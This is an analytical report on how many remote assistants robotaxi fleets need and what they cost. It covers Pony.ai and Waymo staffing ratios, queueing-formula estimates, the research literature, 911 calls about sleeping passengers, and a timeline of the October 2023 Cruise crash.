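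After Pony.ai announced in November 2025 that its newest cars were breaking even in Guangzhou, Kyle Wu of Citi asked what the company had assumed about daily orders, prices, operating hours and the remote assistance ratio. Wang gave precise figures for orders and revenue per car, but for the ratio he said only that the company was on track for one to 30. Because the company had not yet reached that ratio, his answer didn't show how many assistants the Guangzhou cars needed when they broke even.

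A company that presents a falling ratio as progress has an incentive to count in whatever way makes it fall fastest. Better software lowers the ratio, but so does letting cars wait longer for an answer or moving some of the work to people who aren't counted. Changes in Pony.ai's business make such shifts easy, even unintentionally. Under its "joint deployment" arrangement, partner companies buy the cars and can take over ground operations, so some of a car's support staff may work for another firm. Peng also said in May 2026 that the company's new driverless light trucks could use the same remote assistance as its taxis. Once they do, Pony.ai will have to decide whether to count the trucks in the ratio.

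The claims are still somewhat credible because Pony.ai is a listed company, and its executives would take a legal risk if they invented a figure for current operations. One to 20 was a claim about current operations, although "up to" makes it hard to disprove. One to 30 was a forecast, and the calls open with a warning that forecasts may not come true. The figures are good evidence that Pony.ai needed fewer assistants per car in 2025 than in 2024, but they don't reliably show how many were on duty on a given evening.

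They are even less useful for comparing companies. If Peng meant the whole fleet, Pony.ai had about twice as many assistants per vehicle as Waymo did in February 2026. If he meant only cars on the road, the two companies had about the same number per vehicle.

Chinese officials may have better staffing numbers than investors do. The ministry's guidelines require each operator to write a safety plan that specifies its staffing and submit it to the local transport, traffic police and emergency management authorities before starting service.

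## How many assistants a fleet needs in ordinary traffic

In ordinary traffic, a large fleet needs fewer assistants per vehicle than a small one, even if its vehicles request help just as often. China's minimum of one remote officer for every three taxis does not change with fleet size. The number of assistants a fleet needs depends on how many vehicles are on the road, how often each requests help, and how long an assistant takes to handle a request.

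### From requests to workload

Multiplying these quantities gives the workload, which is the average number of assistants who would be busy at once if every request got an immediate answer:

workload = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × handling time in hours

Suppose 1,000 vehicles each send three requests an hour, and each request takes an assistant 36 seconds on average. The 3,000 requests sent each hour take 30 hours of work, so 30 assistants are busy on average. Put another way, each vehicle needs help for 108 seconds an hour, or 3% of the time, and 3% of 1,000 vehicles is 30. This 3% is the middle of the range that Vogt gave for Cruise in 2023.

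A short average handling time can hide a few long requests that make up much of the workload. If 99 requests in 100 take 18 seconds and the other takes half an hour, the average is about 36 seconds, but the one long request accounts for half of the work. A company with this mix of requests that timed only the routine ones, leaving out collisions and stranded vehicles, would underestimate its workload by half.

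The vehicle count should be the number on the road in the busiest hour of a shift, not a weekly average.

### The margin above the workload

A control room with a workload of 30 needs more than 30 assistants. Requests come at irregular intervals, so 25 may be open at one moment and 35 a little later. With only 30 assistants, the queue would keep growing, because time spent idle in quiet periods can't be used to handle requests in busy ones.

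Call centres work out the extra staff they need with the Erlang C formula, which dates from 1917. It uses the workload and the number of staff to calculate how often each possible number of requests will be open at once, then adds up the cases in which all staff are busy. The total is the probability that a new request has to wait. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that staff take them in order, and that no request is withdrawn before it is answered. The last assumption doesn't hold for Waymo, whose vehicles resolve most requests themselves before an assistant replies, so the formula somewhat overestimates how often Waymo's requests have to wait.

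Erlang C is awkward to calculate by hand, but a simple approximation comes close. With *a* for the workload, it is:

staff = a + b√a

The first term covers the average and the second covers the fluctuations. When a count of many independent events averages 30, it typically differs from that average by about √30, or 5.5. The company chooses *b* according to how rarely it wants a vehicle to wait. *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, a tutorial on the mathematics of queues by van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), gives the share of requests that wait in a large pool as 1 / (1 + bΦ(b)/φ(b)). φ(b) is the height of the standard bell curve at *b*, and Φ(b) is the area under the curve to the left of *b*. For b = 2 these are 0.054 and 0.977, so 2.7% of requests wait. The share is 22% for b = 1 and about 0.15% for b = 3.

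The staff numbers in the table come from the approximation with b = 2, rounded up to a whole person. The shares of requests that wait come from the exact Erlang C formula and are slightly above 2.7% because the approximation is less accurate for small pools.

| Vehicles on the road | Time each needs help | Workload | Assistants on duty | Staffing ratio | Requests that wait | Share of time assistants are busy |
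|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3% | 6 | 11 | One to 18 | 5% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 30 | 41 | One to 24 | 4% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 300 | 335 | One to 30 | 3% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 17 | One to 59 | 3% | 59% |

The waits are also short. A request that has to wait will wait, on average, for the average handling time divided by the number of assistants minus the workload. With a handling time of 36 seconds, that is about seven seconds in the fleet of 200 and one second in the fleet of 10,000.

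For 200 vehicles, about the number Cruise had in San Francisco, the formula gives one assistant to 18 vehicles, which is within the range of one to 15–20 that Cruise reported. For Cruise's whole fleet of 400, it gives one to 21. The 3% also comes from Cruise, so the match shows that the company's figures are consistent with one another, but it doesn't prove that Cruise staffed its control room this way. At the ends of Vogt's range, a fleet of 200 needs one assistant for every 25 vehicles if each vehicle needs help 2% of the time, and one for every 14 at 4%. Many other staffing rules would also give a ratio between those two.

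### Pooling and better software

The staffing ratio in the table falls for two unrelated reasons. Between 200 and 10,000 vehicles, it falls because of pooling: chance peaks in one part of a large fleet tend to coincide with lulls in another, so the staffing margin grows only with the square root of the workload. For vehicles that drive equally well, five separate control rooms with 200 vehicles each would need 55 assistants in total, while a single room for all 1,000 needs 41.

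If better software cuts the share of time that vehicles need help from 3% to 1%, the fleet needs one assistant for every 59 vehicles instead of one for every 24. The number of assistants falls by 59%, while the need for help falls by 67%, because a smaller workload benefits less from pooling.

Pooling assistants across a larger fleet reduces the number needed per vehicle, but only up to a limit. If each vehicle needs help 3% of the time, a fleet of any size needs at least one assistant for every 33 vehicles, because at that ratio every assistant is busy all the time. A fleet of 10,000 is already close to this limit. Better software can reduce staffing further, with no limit in the formula, but going from one assistant per 30 vehicles to one per 60 would take vehicles that need about half as much help.

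Companies that present a falling ratio of assistants to vehicles as technical progress rarely separate the effect of a larger fleet from the effect of vehicles needing less help. Pony.ai reported one assistant to 20 vehicles in May 2025 and aimed for one to 30 by the end of that year, while its fleet grew from 270 vehicles in 2024 to more than 900 in November 2025. If the first ratio described the fleet of 270, and if Pony.ai ran a single pool with b = 2, its vehicles needed help about 2.9% of the time. Under the same assumptions, one to 30 with 900 vehicles would require 2.3%. Each assistant could therefore serve 50% more vehicles even though each vehicle needed only about a fifth less help.

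Waymo has less to gain from further pooling. With b = 2, its 70 assistants in February 2026 could handle enough work to keep about 55 of them busy on average. By November, the fleet and its mileage had grown by half. If the vehicles still needed help as often as before, Waymo would need 101 assistants, only slightly fewer than the 105 it would need if staffing grew in proportion to the fleet. A much lower number on duty would mean that the vehicles needed less help or waited longer for it.

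These figures assume that any free assistant can take any request. Waymo certifies its assistants for particular types of task and keeps collisions for its Event Response Team, so it has several smaller, overlapping pools, each of which needs its own margin of spare assistants. The same applies when companies run separate control rooms. Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020) propose a national system for remote help, modelled on air traffic control, in *Beyond safety drivers*. They point out that centres run by individual companies would need more staff in total because each would be smaller.

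### When requests arrive together

The formula's weakest assumption is that vehicles request help independently of each other. A lorry that blocks a street can stop ten robotaxis within a few minutes, and all of them may request help with the same lorry. Rain can make every vehicle in a city slightly more likely to request help for an entire afternoon. Both the sudden cluster of requests and the sustained increase require more staff than the square-root formula gives.

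In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020) study requests that arrive in batches. The batches come from a design called look-ahead assistance. When a vehicle predicts trouble ahead, it sends its situation to the control room, where software simulates many ways the next few seconds could unfold. A different person answers each simulated case, and the vehicle receives the answers before it reaches the difficult spot. One vehicle's request therefore creates a hundred or more tasks at once, whereas Waymo's system matches each request with one assistant.

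Daw and colleagues based their main example on the annual mileage of a New York taxi, 70,000 miles, and the rate at which Cruise's test cars in San Francisco left automated mode in 2018, once every 5,205 miles. They assumed that tasks take one minute on average and aimed for open tasks to outnumber staff no more than 0.1% of the time. They then calculated how many staff were needed for typical batches of 100, 250 and 500 tasks.

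With the largest batches, of 500 tasks, a centre needs more people than there are vehicles until the fleet reaches about 1,000 taxis. On average, hardly any of them would be working. If the evening shift lasts 12 hours, 1,000 taxis send about two requests an hour, and 500 one-minute tasks per request would keep an average of only 16 people busy. The square-root formula would give a staff of 24, but each request would bring them 500 tasks at once.

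Daw and colleagues also estimated the staff needed for all traffic in the ten largest American metropolitan areas at the busiest hour, using Waymo's lower rate of one disengagement in 11,154 miles. New York needs 27.1 times the batch size, so batches of 100 tasks would take 2,710 people for a region with 9.3 million vehicles. Los Angeles needs 21.5 times the batch size. Minneapolis needs 11.7 times, more than half as much as Los Angeles, although people there drive less than half as many miles. Pooling therefore still saves staff when requests come in batches, but doubling the batch size exactly doubles the staff needed.

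The same mathematics can describe groups of vehicles that request help at the same moment. In the simplest case, where every batch contains *n* requests, the approximation of Daw and colleagues amounts to replacing √a with √(a(n+1)/2). A fleet of 1,000 with a workload of 30 then needs 44 assistants if requests always come in pairs and 56 if they always come in tens. Fifty-six assistants is one for every 18 vehicles, the same ratio as for the fleet of 200 with independent requests, so clusters of ten would cancel the benefit of having five times as many vehicles. Daw and colleagues offer the approximation as a guide to intuition, and real clusters vary in size, but most companies probably have to allow for some clustering.

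Hampshire and colleagues found a smaller effect when requests arrive in bursts rather than all at once. They assumed that 10% of vehicles were driverless and that each disengagement took ten minutes. At the busiest hour, New York would need 103 remote workers if requests were independent and 122 if they were highly bursty, an increase of 18%. Phoenix, with a third of the mileage, would need 54 instead of 43, an increase of 26%, which fits the expectation that bursts affect smaller operations proportionately more.

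Large fleets are more easily overwhelmed when rain makes every vehicle need more help. Lulls in one district no longer offset peaks in another, so the control room has to rely on spare capacity, and large pools have the least relative to their normal workload. In the table, the 11 assistants for 200 vehicles can keep up until each vehicle needs help 5.5% of the time, almost twice the normal 3%. The 41 assistants for 1,000 vehicles can keep up until 4.1%, and the 335 for 10,000 vehicles only until 3.35%. If rain raised the share to 4%, an average of 400 vehicles in the largest fleet would need help at any moment, with only 335 assistants to serve them, and the queue would lengthen until the rain stopped. Pooling lets a large fleet use fewer assistants per vehicle but leaves it with less spare capacity, which matters most when a citywide failure makes a large part of the fleet need help at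 once.

Companies can prepare for some of this by scheduling more assistants on holidays and when snowstorms are forecast. They would have to base the number of extra assistants on past storms, because the square-root margin covers only random variation around a known average.

Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, used sensor data to reconstruct a full Wednesday of interstate traffic in Los Angeles, Orange and San Bernardino counties, including 1,097 places where vehicles merge. In their simulation, an automated vehicle needed a remote supervisor whenever it was about to merge and another vehicle was close enough to collide with it. The highest number of such vehicles at any second was the number of supervisors needed that day. In every scenario, this was more than 99% below the number needed to put a supervisor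 in every vehicle, and combining the counties reduced it further. The traffic included rush hours and platoons of cars, so a shared pool evidently still reduces the number of supervisors needed when vehicles cluster as they ordinarily do on a freeway. But the simulation covers only merges on a single normal weekday.

### An estimate for all US driving

In *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (2020), Noah Goodall used Erlang C to estimate how many remote operators the United States would need if every vehicle in the country drove itself and occasionally required help.

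He began with national mileage on a Friday and found the busiest hour of each 12-hour shift. He then used the average American driving speed to convert the mileage in those hours into vehicles on the road, which gave 25.3 million for the day shift and 17.7 million for the night shift. No company had published how often its vehicles requested help, so he substituted the rate at which Waymo's test cars left automated mode in California in 2018, which works out to once in 397 hours of driving. He assumed each request took five minutes. His target was that a vehicle would need help when every assistant was busy no more often than an airline pilot becomes incapacitated, about once in 4.3 million hours.

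The calculated total was 19,072 operators on the payroll, which covers both shifts with two crews each so that people can work four days on and four days off. The total falls to 4,074 at one minute per request and rises to 37,538 at ten minutes.

The strict target adds surprisingly few operators. Goodall's inputs give a workload of about 5,300 operators in the day and 3,700 at night, or 18,000 people with two crews, so the extra staff needed to cover chance variation is around 6%. He found that tightening the target from one in 100 to one in a billion took only 6.3% more operators. A pool of thousands needs few extra operators to make an immediate answer nearly certain, as long as requests are independent.

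The estimate depends almost entirely on the request rate, and Goodall's rate of one request in 397 hours was probably far too low for the vehicles that companies actually run. Cruise's cars opened a session every 16 to 20 minutes, more than a thousand times as often. Part of the difference is in what the rates count. A test car leaves automated mode when the system fails or the safety driver decides to take over, while a driverless car may also ask for a confirmation that it turns out not to need. Goodall acknowledged that future vehicles might ask more often than the test reports suggested. With the 3% from the earlier example, his method would give about 2.6 million people instead of 19,072, in a country that had 4.4 million professional drivers at the time.

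Goodall also tested what would happen if a terrorist attack put a million extra vehicles on the road during the busiest hour. At night, 57% of requests would have to wait, for an average of eight seconds. In the day, only 16% would wait, for less than a second. The test assumed that each extra vehicle would still need help just once in 397 hours, so it covers heavier traffic but not an event that makes each vehicle need help more often.

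He later considered such an event in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024). He estimated that 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment and compared them with his 19,072 operators for the entire country. If a lockdown made all the Boston vehicles need a remote driver at once, there would be nearly eight vehicles for each operator. The real shortage would be worse, because only around 5,600 operators would be at work during the day, or one for every 26 Boston vehicles.

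### When the remote worker drives

A fleet can save many staff only if its vehicles need a person for a small part of the time. Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023) simulated lorries with no automated driving system in the Dutch province of South Holland, in *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*. A remote driver drives each lorry for the whole trip and is free to drive another only while workers load or unload it. If no driver is free when a lorry is ready to leave, it waits at the dock.

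The simulation drew its trips from a detailed model of Dutch freight and assigned 1% of the tours (1,244) to remote drivers. Each driver needed up to three minutes to take over a lorry and had to rest for 45 minutes after four and a half hours. Madadi and colleagues varied the number of drivers from 0.3 to one per lorry.

With a nine-hour working day, 0.6 drivers per lorry, or one driver for every 1.7 lorries, were enough to complete all the tours with almost no delay. At 0.5 drivers per lorry, lorries waited between four and ten minutes on average and the day's work took 5 to 10% longer. At 0.3, lorries that had to queue waited 85 minutes on average and the work took 86% longer. The company would still save on wages at 0.5, because total hours on duty were 47% lower than with a driver in every cab, but this leaves out the cost of idle lorries.

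The ratio is much higher than for robotaxis because each lorry on tour needs a person half the time instead of 3% of the time. An average tour lasts 7.4 hours, of which the lorry spends 3.7 on the road. One driver can therefore serve at most two lorries on tour, however large the fleet. For 250 lorries the workload is 126, and the workload formula with b = 2 gives 149 drivers, or 0.6 per lorry. The match with the simulation is partly luck, since the formula doesn't account for rest breaks or the morning rush of departures.

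Spreading the work over 24 hours improved the ratio, because fewer lorries were on the road at once. In the best case, 250 people drove 800 lorries, a ratio of one to 3.2, with average waits of 4 to 12 minutes. China's minimum of one to three would therefore provide enough staff to drive such a fleet remotely from start to finish.

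## What the staffing ratio costs and saves

A remote assistant who costs $40 an hour and serves 20 vehicles adds $2 to the cost of running each vehicle for an hour. The general formula is:

assistance cost per vehicle-hour = hourly cost of an assistant / vehicles per assistant

The $40 is an illustrative figure for the full cost of staffing one desk for an hour, including payroll taxes, benefits and paid time off.

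| Staffing ratio | Cost per vehicle-hour | Saving compared with one to one | Cost per mile, counting vehicles on the road | Cost per mile, counting the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One to one | $40.00 | None | $2.67 | $5.00 |
| One to three | $13.33 | 67% | $0.89 | $1.67 |
| One to 20 | $2.00 | 95% | $0.13 | $0.25 |
| One to 43 | $0.93 | 98% | $0.06 | $0.12 |
| One to 100 | $0.40 | 99% | $0.03 | $0.05 |

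The cost per mile depends on which vehicles the ratio counts. The table assumes 15 miles an hour for a vehicle on the road and 8 for a vehicle in the fleet. The second figure is Waymo's average over every hour of the week. Waymo's ratio of one to 43 covers the whole fleet, so the last column applies to it. At $40 an hour, its 70 assistants would cost about $470,000 a week. Waymo drove 4 million miles and provided 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, so the cost comes to 12 cents a mile, or $1.18 a ride.

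The savings shrink quickly as each remote assistant covers more vehicles. Moving from one assistant per vehicle to one per 20 vehicles saves $38 per vehicle-hour. Moving from there to one per 43 saves another $1.07, and moving from one per 43 to one per 100 saves another 53 cents.

### Replacing the driver

A company gains little by replacing each driver with a remote assistant, because assistants are not cheaper than drivers. Goodall noted that the only cost advantage of a one-to-one ratio is being able to hire in a country with lower wages. He cited median pay of $12.49 an hour for American taxi and ride-hailing drivers, while a call-centre company charged $22 to $28 an hour for a dedicated operator in North America. Even with one assistant for every three vehicles, an assistant who costs $40 an hour adds $13.33 per vehicle-hour, slightly more than that driver earned. The driver's wage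 is several years old and leaves out the employer's other costs, so a one-to-three ratio may save money, but the saving would be modest.

*Integrated Multi-Modal Transit Network Design via Dynamic Line Generation* (2026), a transport-planning paper, gives a newer estimate that points the same way. It puts the cost of a taxi service at $3 a mile, including 82 cents to own and run the vehicle and $1.39 that appears to be the driver's wage. Remote assistance at one to three would cost $1.67 a mile, more than the driver. At one to 20 it would cost 25 cents, so the company would save $1.14 of the $1.39, or more than 80%. Moving to one to 43 would raise the saving only to $1.27, and one to 100 to $1.34.

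The saving also disappears if an attendant still rides in the vehicle. *The Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles in Microtransit Systems* (2026), a study of on-demand shuttles in Atlanta, notes that operators of self-driving shuttles often keep an attendant on board and increasingly use remote agents too. Atlanta's existing eight-seat shuttles cost an estimated $50 to $70 an hour each. Replacing the driver with an attendant would leave most of the wage bill in place, and the remote agents would add to it.

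### The bill for a large fleet

A fleet of 100,000 vehicles in service day and night would need about 2,330 assistants on duty at all times at a ratio of one assistant to 43 vehicles. This would cost $815 million a year, compared with $350 million at one to 100. Both totals assume the same staffing at every hour. If half the vehicles were parked for eight hours a night and the company cut its night shift to match, the $815 million would fall to about $680 million.

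Each of those desks takes about five employees. The minimum of 4.2 assumes that people on a 40-hour week spend all 2,080 of their paid hours a year at their desks. Five weeks of holiday, sickness and training leave 1,880 hours. An hour of breaks in every eight-hour shift leaves about 1,650, which raises the minimum to 5.3 employees per desk. At $40 an hour, a desk costs about $350,000 a year, enough for five people at $70,000 each. The fleet of 100,000 would have nearly 12,000 remote assistants on the payroll.

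### Assistance and the other costs of a robotaxi

In 2019 General Motors put the cost of ride-hailing at about $3 a mile and expected it to fall to about $1 without a driver, according to Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* (2019). Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that carmakers assumed their vehicles would be unrealistically busy and that someone would have to pay for remote oversight.

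Nunes and Hernandez built a cost model from San Francisco taxi data. The Drive's *MIT Paper Tackles The Challenging Economics Of Autonomous Taxis* lists its main inputs as $15,000 for the vehicle (which they admitted was too low), $250,000 for a taxi licence, $9,600 a year for insurance and $211,662 a year for remote oversight. The oversight figure is $24.16 for every hour of the year, so it probably covers one desk staffed day and night.

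The model gave a cost of between $1.58 and $6.01 a mile, with little further gain from scale beyond about ten taxis. The division at the start of this section explains why the gains would level off so early. If a taxi drives 70,000 miles a year, about as far as a Waymo vehicle does, that desk costs $3.02 a mile when it serves one taxi, 30 cents when it serves ten, and 7 cents when it serves 43. Going from one taxi to ten therefore saves $2.72 a mile, and going from ten to 43 saves another 23 cents.

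Even the lowest estimate was far above the cost of a private car, which The Drive puts at 72 cents a mile. The Truth About Cars' *Study Says Autonomous Taxis Will Cost Users More Than Car Ownership* (2020) gives 52 cents for a thrifty owner of a used car. In the published version of the paper, *Autonomous taxis & public health* (2020), Nunes and Hernandez calculated that closing the gap would require taxis to be in use 100% of the time instead of 52%, and operators to accept a profit of 17 cents a mile instead of 27. Once about ten vehicles share a supervisor, empty vehicles are a bigger obstacle to closing the gap than oversight is.

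Waymo's cars in California still drove nearly half their miles without passengers in the third quarter of 2026. If its whole fleet had the same share of empty miles, remote assistance at 12 cents a mile would cost 23 cents for each mile with a passenger.

At one assistant to 43 vehicles, assistance costs about $8,150 per vehicle a year, less than the $9,600 that Nunes and Hernandez allowed for insurance. Depreciation is probably larger than either. Peng said in the *Second Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* that Pony.ai designed the driving equipment on its newest cars to last 600,000 km, or about 373,000 miles. If the rest of the car lasts as long, every $10,000 of the purchase price adds 2.7 cents a mile in depreciation. Depreciation would then exceed Waymo's assistance cost for any vehicle that costs more than about $45,000, including its sensors and computers.

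Cleaning, charging and ground support are harder to price. Better software can halve the number of assistance requests, but every car still has to be charged and cleaned. Waymo recovers some of the cleaning cost by charging riders $50 for a mess they report and $100 for one that the next passenger finds. Remote assistants can't shut doors that passengers leave open, so Waymo pays nearby gig workers to do it.

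R Street Institute's *Road safety, health inequity and the imminence of autonomous vehicles* argues that robotaxis are unlikely to save riders much because regulation requires human oversight. That would be true with about one assistant per vehicle, but with one for every 20 or more vehicles, oversight costs so much less than a driver that high fares must have other causes. McKinsey's *What is a self driving car* estimates a total cost of $8.20 a mile in 2024 for a fleet of 1,000 vehicles in a typical American city, falling to about $1.30 by 2035 if the business grows large. Waymo's 12 cents a mile would be about 1.5% of the first figure and 9% of the second. Assistance will therefore make up a larger share of the total as other costs fall, unless the staffing ratio falls too.

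### Pony.ai's break-even

Pony.ai publishes its revenue per car, which gives some idea of how much a robotaxi operator can spend on assistance. In Guangzhou in November 2025, each of its newest cars took in about 299 yuan a day from 23 orders, after discounts and other deductions, according to MarketBeat's *Pony AI Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). In Shenzhen in February 2026, the average was 338 yuan, again from 23 orders, according to the company's *Pony.ai Achieves Gen-7 Robotaxi Unit Economics Breakeven in Shenzhen*. ChinaEVHome's *Pony.ai Achieves Per-Robotaxi Profitability in China’s Two Cities* (2026) converts the Shenzhen figure to $49.30, or just over $2 an order.

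The company announced that its cars had broken even in both cities. According to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai's 7th-Generation Robotaxi Achieves Profitability in Shenzhen*, this means a car's daily revenue covers its direct operating costs. Huxiu lists these as depreciation of the car and its driving equipment, charging, maintenance, remote assistance, insurance and ground staff. The calculation excludes the costs of head-office research, starting in new cities and expanding abroad.

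Pony.ai didn't say what staffing ratio it used, but its revenue limits what it could spend on assistants. Three cars that each earn 338 yuan a day bring in 1,014 yuan, or about 42 yuan ($6.20) an hour over 24 hours. An assistant who cost 42 yuan an hour would take all the revenue at one assistant to three cars, 15% of it at one to 20 and 10% at one to 30. The revenue also has to cover the car, its electricity and its insurance, so breaking even at one to three would require assistants who cost far less than 42 yuan an hour.

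If the cars ran only 16 hours a day, an assistant overseeing three of them could cost more, up to 63 yuan an hour, before using up the revenue. But Pony.ai extended its service in both cities to 24 hours in 2025. Its break-even claims are therefore indirect evidence that it was staffing these cars well below the transport ministry's minimum. Its statements about the ratio had left that uncertain.

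Pony.ai also cut the cost of parts for its driving equipment by 70% from the previous generation, and then by another 20% for cars built in 2026. Its insurance premium per car fell 19% at the latest renewal, to about 40% of the premium for a taxi with a driver, according to *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*. In 2025, Pony.ai's premium was about half that of a taxi with a driver.

Pony.ai as a whole still loses money. Caixin's *Pony AI Achieves Per-Vehicle Profit Milestone in Two Cities* (2026) reports that the company lost 1.2 billion yuan in 2025, excluding some accounting items, while its robotaxis brought in 116 million yuan. In the third quarter of 2026, it had a gross profit of $7.9 million and operating expenses of $76.6 million.

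Remote assistance accounts for very little of that gap. If Pony.ai had one assistant for every 30 cars across all 2,768 cars, at 42 yuan an hour each, they would cost about $5 million a year. Eliminating that expense would reduce the operating loss, which was $68.7 million in the third quarter alone, by less than 2%. Using fewer assistants per car helps Pony.ai show partners that a car can earn back its costs, but it can't make the company profitable at this size.

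### Assistants in other countries

A company can also cut the cost of assistance by hiring where wages are lower. The call-centre company that Goodall cited charged $8 to $15 an hour outside North America, 47 to 64% less than its North American price. Those 2020 prices are for ordinary telephone agents, and trained remote assistants may well cost more in both places.

Waymo has about half its assistants in the Philippines. At the call-centre prices, placing 35 of 70 desks abroad would save $13 to $14 per desk-hour, or about $4 million a year. That would cut the total wage bill by roughly a quarter to a third, as much as going from one assistant per 43 cars to about one per 60 with everyone in the United States. The saving is only 2 cents a mile. Waymo may have other reasons for the arrangement, such as the time difference. Night in Arizona is daytime in the Philippines, so fewer people have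 to work overnight.

Foreign wages matter much more when each worker handles few vehicles. Hiring abroad saves $13 to $14 per vehicle-hour at a ratio of one worker to one vehicle, compared with about 30 cents at one to 43. Goodall saw more scope for moving lorry driving abroad than taxi driving, because American lorry drivers earned a median of $21 an hour. Operators can also combine the savings from lower wages and fewer drivers. Madadi and colleagues found that 0.4 remote drivers per lorry could be enough if the operator accepted small delays, which would save up to 60% of driver labour. Hiring those drivers at half the hourly cost would bring the saving to 80%, if the connection was good enough to drive a lorry from another country.

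### Whether competition keeps pushing the ratio down

Many people in the industry expect competition to keep reducing the number of assistants. Carrier Management (2022) reported that companies were under growing pressure to cut costs, including by using fewer people, because investors had become reluctant to fund driverless cars. Huxiu makes a related argument about the current Chinese market. Ride-hailing platforms and fleet owners can choose between Pony.ai, WeRide and Apollo Go, and they are more likely to order again from a supplier that can add vehicles without adding many staff.

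The incentive to cut staffing grows with the fleet. Vogt's remark that further cuts would save Cruise little was reasonable for a company with 400 cars. At $40 an hour, going from one assistant per 20 cars to one per 43 would have saved it less than $4 million a year. For a fleet of 100,000, going from one per 43 to one per 100 would save $465 million a year, or about 7 cents a mile. Passengers would hardly notice that in a fare, but shareholders would, because it is a quarter of the 27-cent profit per mile in Nunes and Hernandez's model.

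Spare assistants, however, can be very cheap. In the earlier example, a fleet with 10,000 vehicles on the road needed 335 assistants, and about 3% of requests had to wait. The square-root formula gives 352 assistants if the company wants almost no requests to wait. The extra 17 people on duty cost 7 cents per vehicle-hour, or about half a cent per mile at 15 mph. Even a highly competitive company would gain almost nothing by removing them, and it would have longer queues every day.

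Spare capacity for an emergency costs far more. If a storm doubled the share of time each vehicle needed help, from 3% to 6%, the same company would need 649 assistants to keep answering promptly, nearly twice as many as normal. Keeping the extra 314 on duty at all times would cost $110 million a year, or 8 cents a mile, and they would have nothing to do on a normal day. Staff on call at home would be cheaper but would take time to start work.

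Competition is therefore most likely to make companies cut the staff they keep in reserve for rare events. Doing so saves significant money, and the service looks just as good until a large part of the fleet needs help at once. Koopman expects in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that vehicles will keep meeting situations they can't handle safely and will need people for the foreseeable future, so better software doesn't remove the problem. The companies also don't bear all the consequences of a slow response, since other road users wait behind the stopped car and first responders may have to move it.

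### Emergency calls about sleeping riders

Public services also take on some of a driver's work. A taxi driver can shake a sleeping passenger awake, but a remote assistant can only talk through the car's speakers and watch through its interior cameras. If the passenger doesn't respond, companies often require the assistant to call 911. Carlson and Lung (2026), in *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls*, describe a Los Angeles rider, Ditto Kasendar, who woke to find firefighters opening the door. His six-minute trip had ended nearly an hour earlier, and a Waymo assistant had repeatedly tried to wake him.

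Digital Trends' *Robotaxis have a passenger problem that no one thought of* reports that San Francisco agencies complained to the state regulator about three earlier calls of this kind, made by Cruise staff within a couple of months. Calls have increased as the service has grown. Austin recorded 99 calls about "sleepers" in Waymo's first nine months there. San Francisco had 250 in 2025, according to Austin officials quoted in TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, a longer version of the same article, but San Francisco would not give a number.

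Roger Patterson, a commander in Austin's ambulance service, said that dispatchers treat a call as a possible heart attack if the remote assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing. Only about 3% of the calls end with a trip to hospital. Calling for help is sometimes right. In December 2025, a Waymo assistant contacted 911 about a passenger who was giving birth in the back seat in San Francisco. But nearly all the sleeping passengers only needed someone to open the door and wake them, and Austin sent emergency crews to do it.

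Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, argues that local governments are "massively subsidizing" automated driving, and that companies have less reason to solve a problem when someone else takes responsibility for it. "Massively" seems too strong for sleeping riders alone. Even at an assumed $1,000 a call, San Francisco's 250 calls would have cost $250,000, less than a single assistance desk costs in a year. The more serious harm, though harder to put in dollars, is that a crew waking a passenger may be late for someone whose heart has stopped.

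More remote assistants would not prevent most of these 911 calls, because an assistant cannot physically wake a passenger. But having few assistants per vehicle may affect how soon one gives up and calls 911. At $40 an hour, ten minutes spent trying to wake a passenger costs the company $6.67 and keeps the assistant from helping other vehicles. Sending a roadside worker would cost more and might take longer, while calling 911 costs the company almost nothing.

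## What an assistant can do when one vehicle fails dangerously

Remote assistants can rarely prevent a collision, because it is usually over before they see it. A car at 30 mph covers 67 metres in the five seconds an answer might take. Waymo acknowledged in its reply to Markey that requests "aren't designed to help the AV with real-time collision avoidance".

A remote assistant could still limit the harm after a collision, or keep an uncertain vehicle from doing something dangerous. Two American cases show how this can go wrong. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while its remote staff were still connecting. In 2026, a Waymo assistant responded in time but gave the wrong answer, and the car passed a school bus that was picking up children.

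### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in central San Francisco. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car with nobody aboard. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for a fraction of a second, and then drove another 20 feet (six metres) with her trapped underneath.

The most detailed evidence is in a regulatory filing by Cruise (2024), which contains an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines. Cruise commissioned both, and Koopman advises readers to assume that they present the company as favourably as possible. The table counts seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit the woman.

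| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane; braking now would still prevent contact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the car's video and sound |
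| 5.8 | The car detects a wheel problem and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

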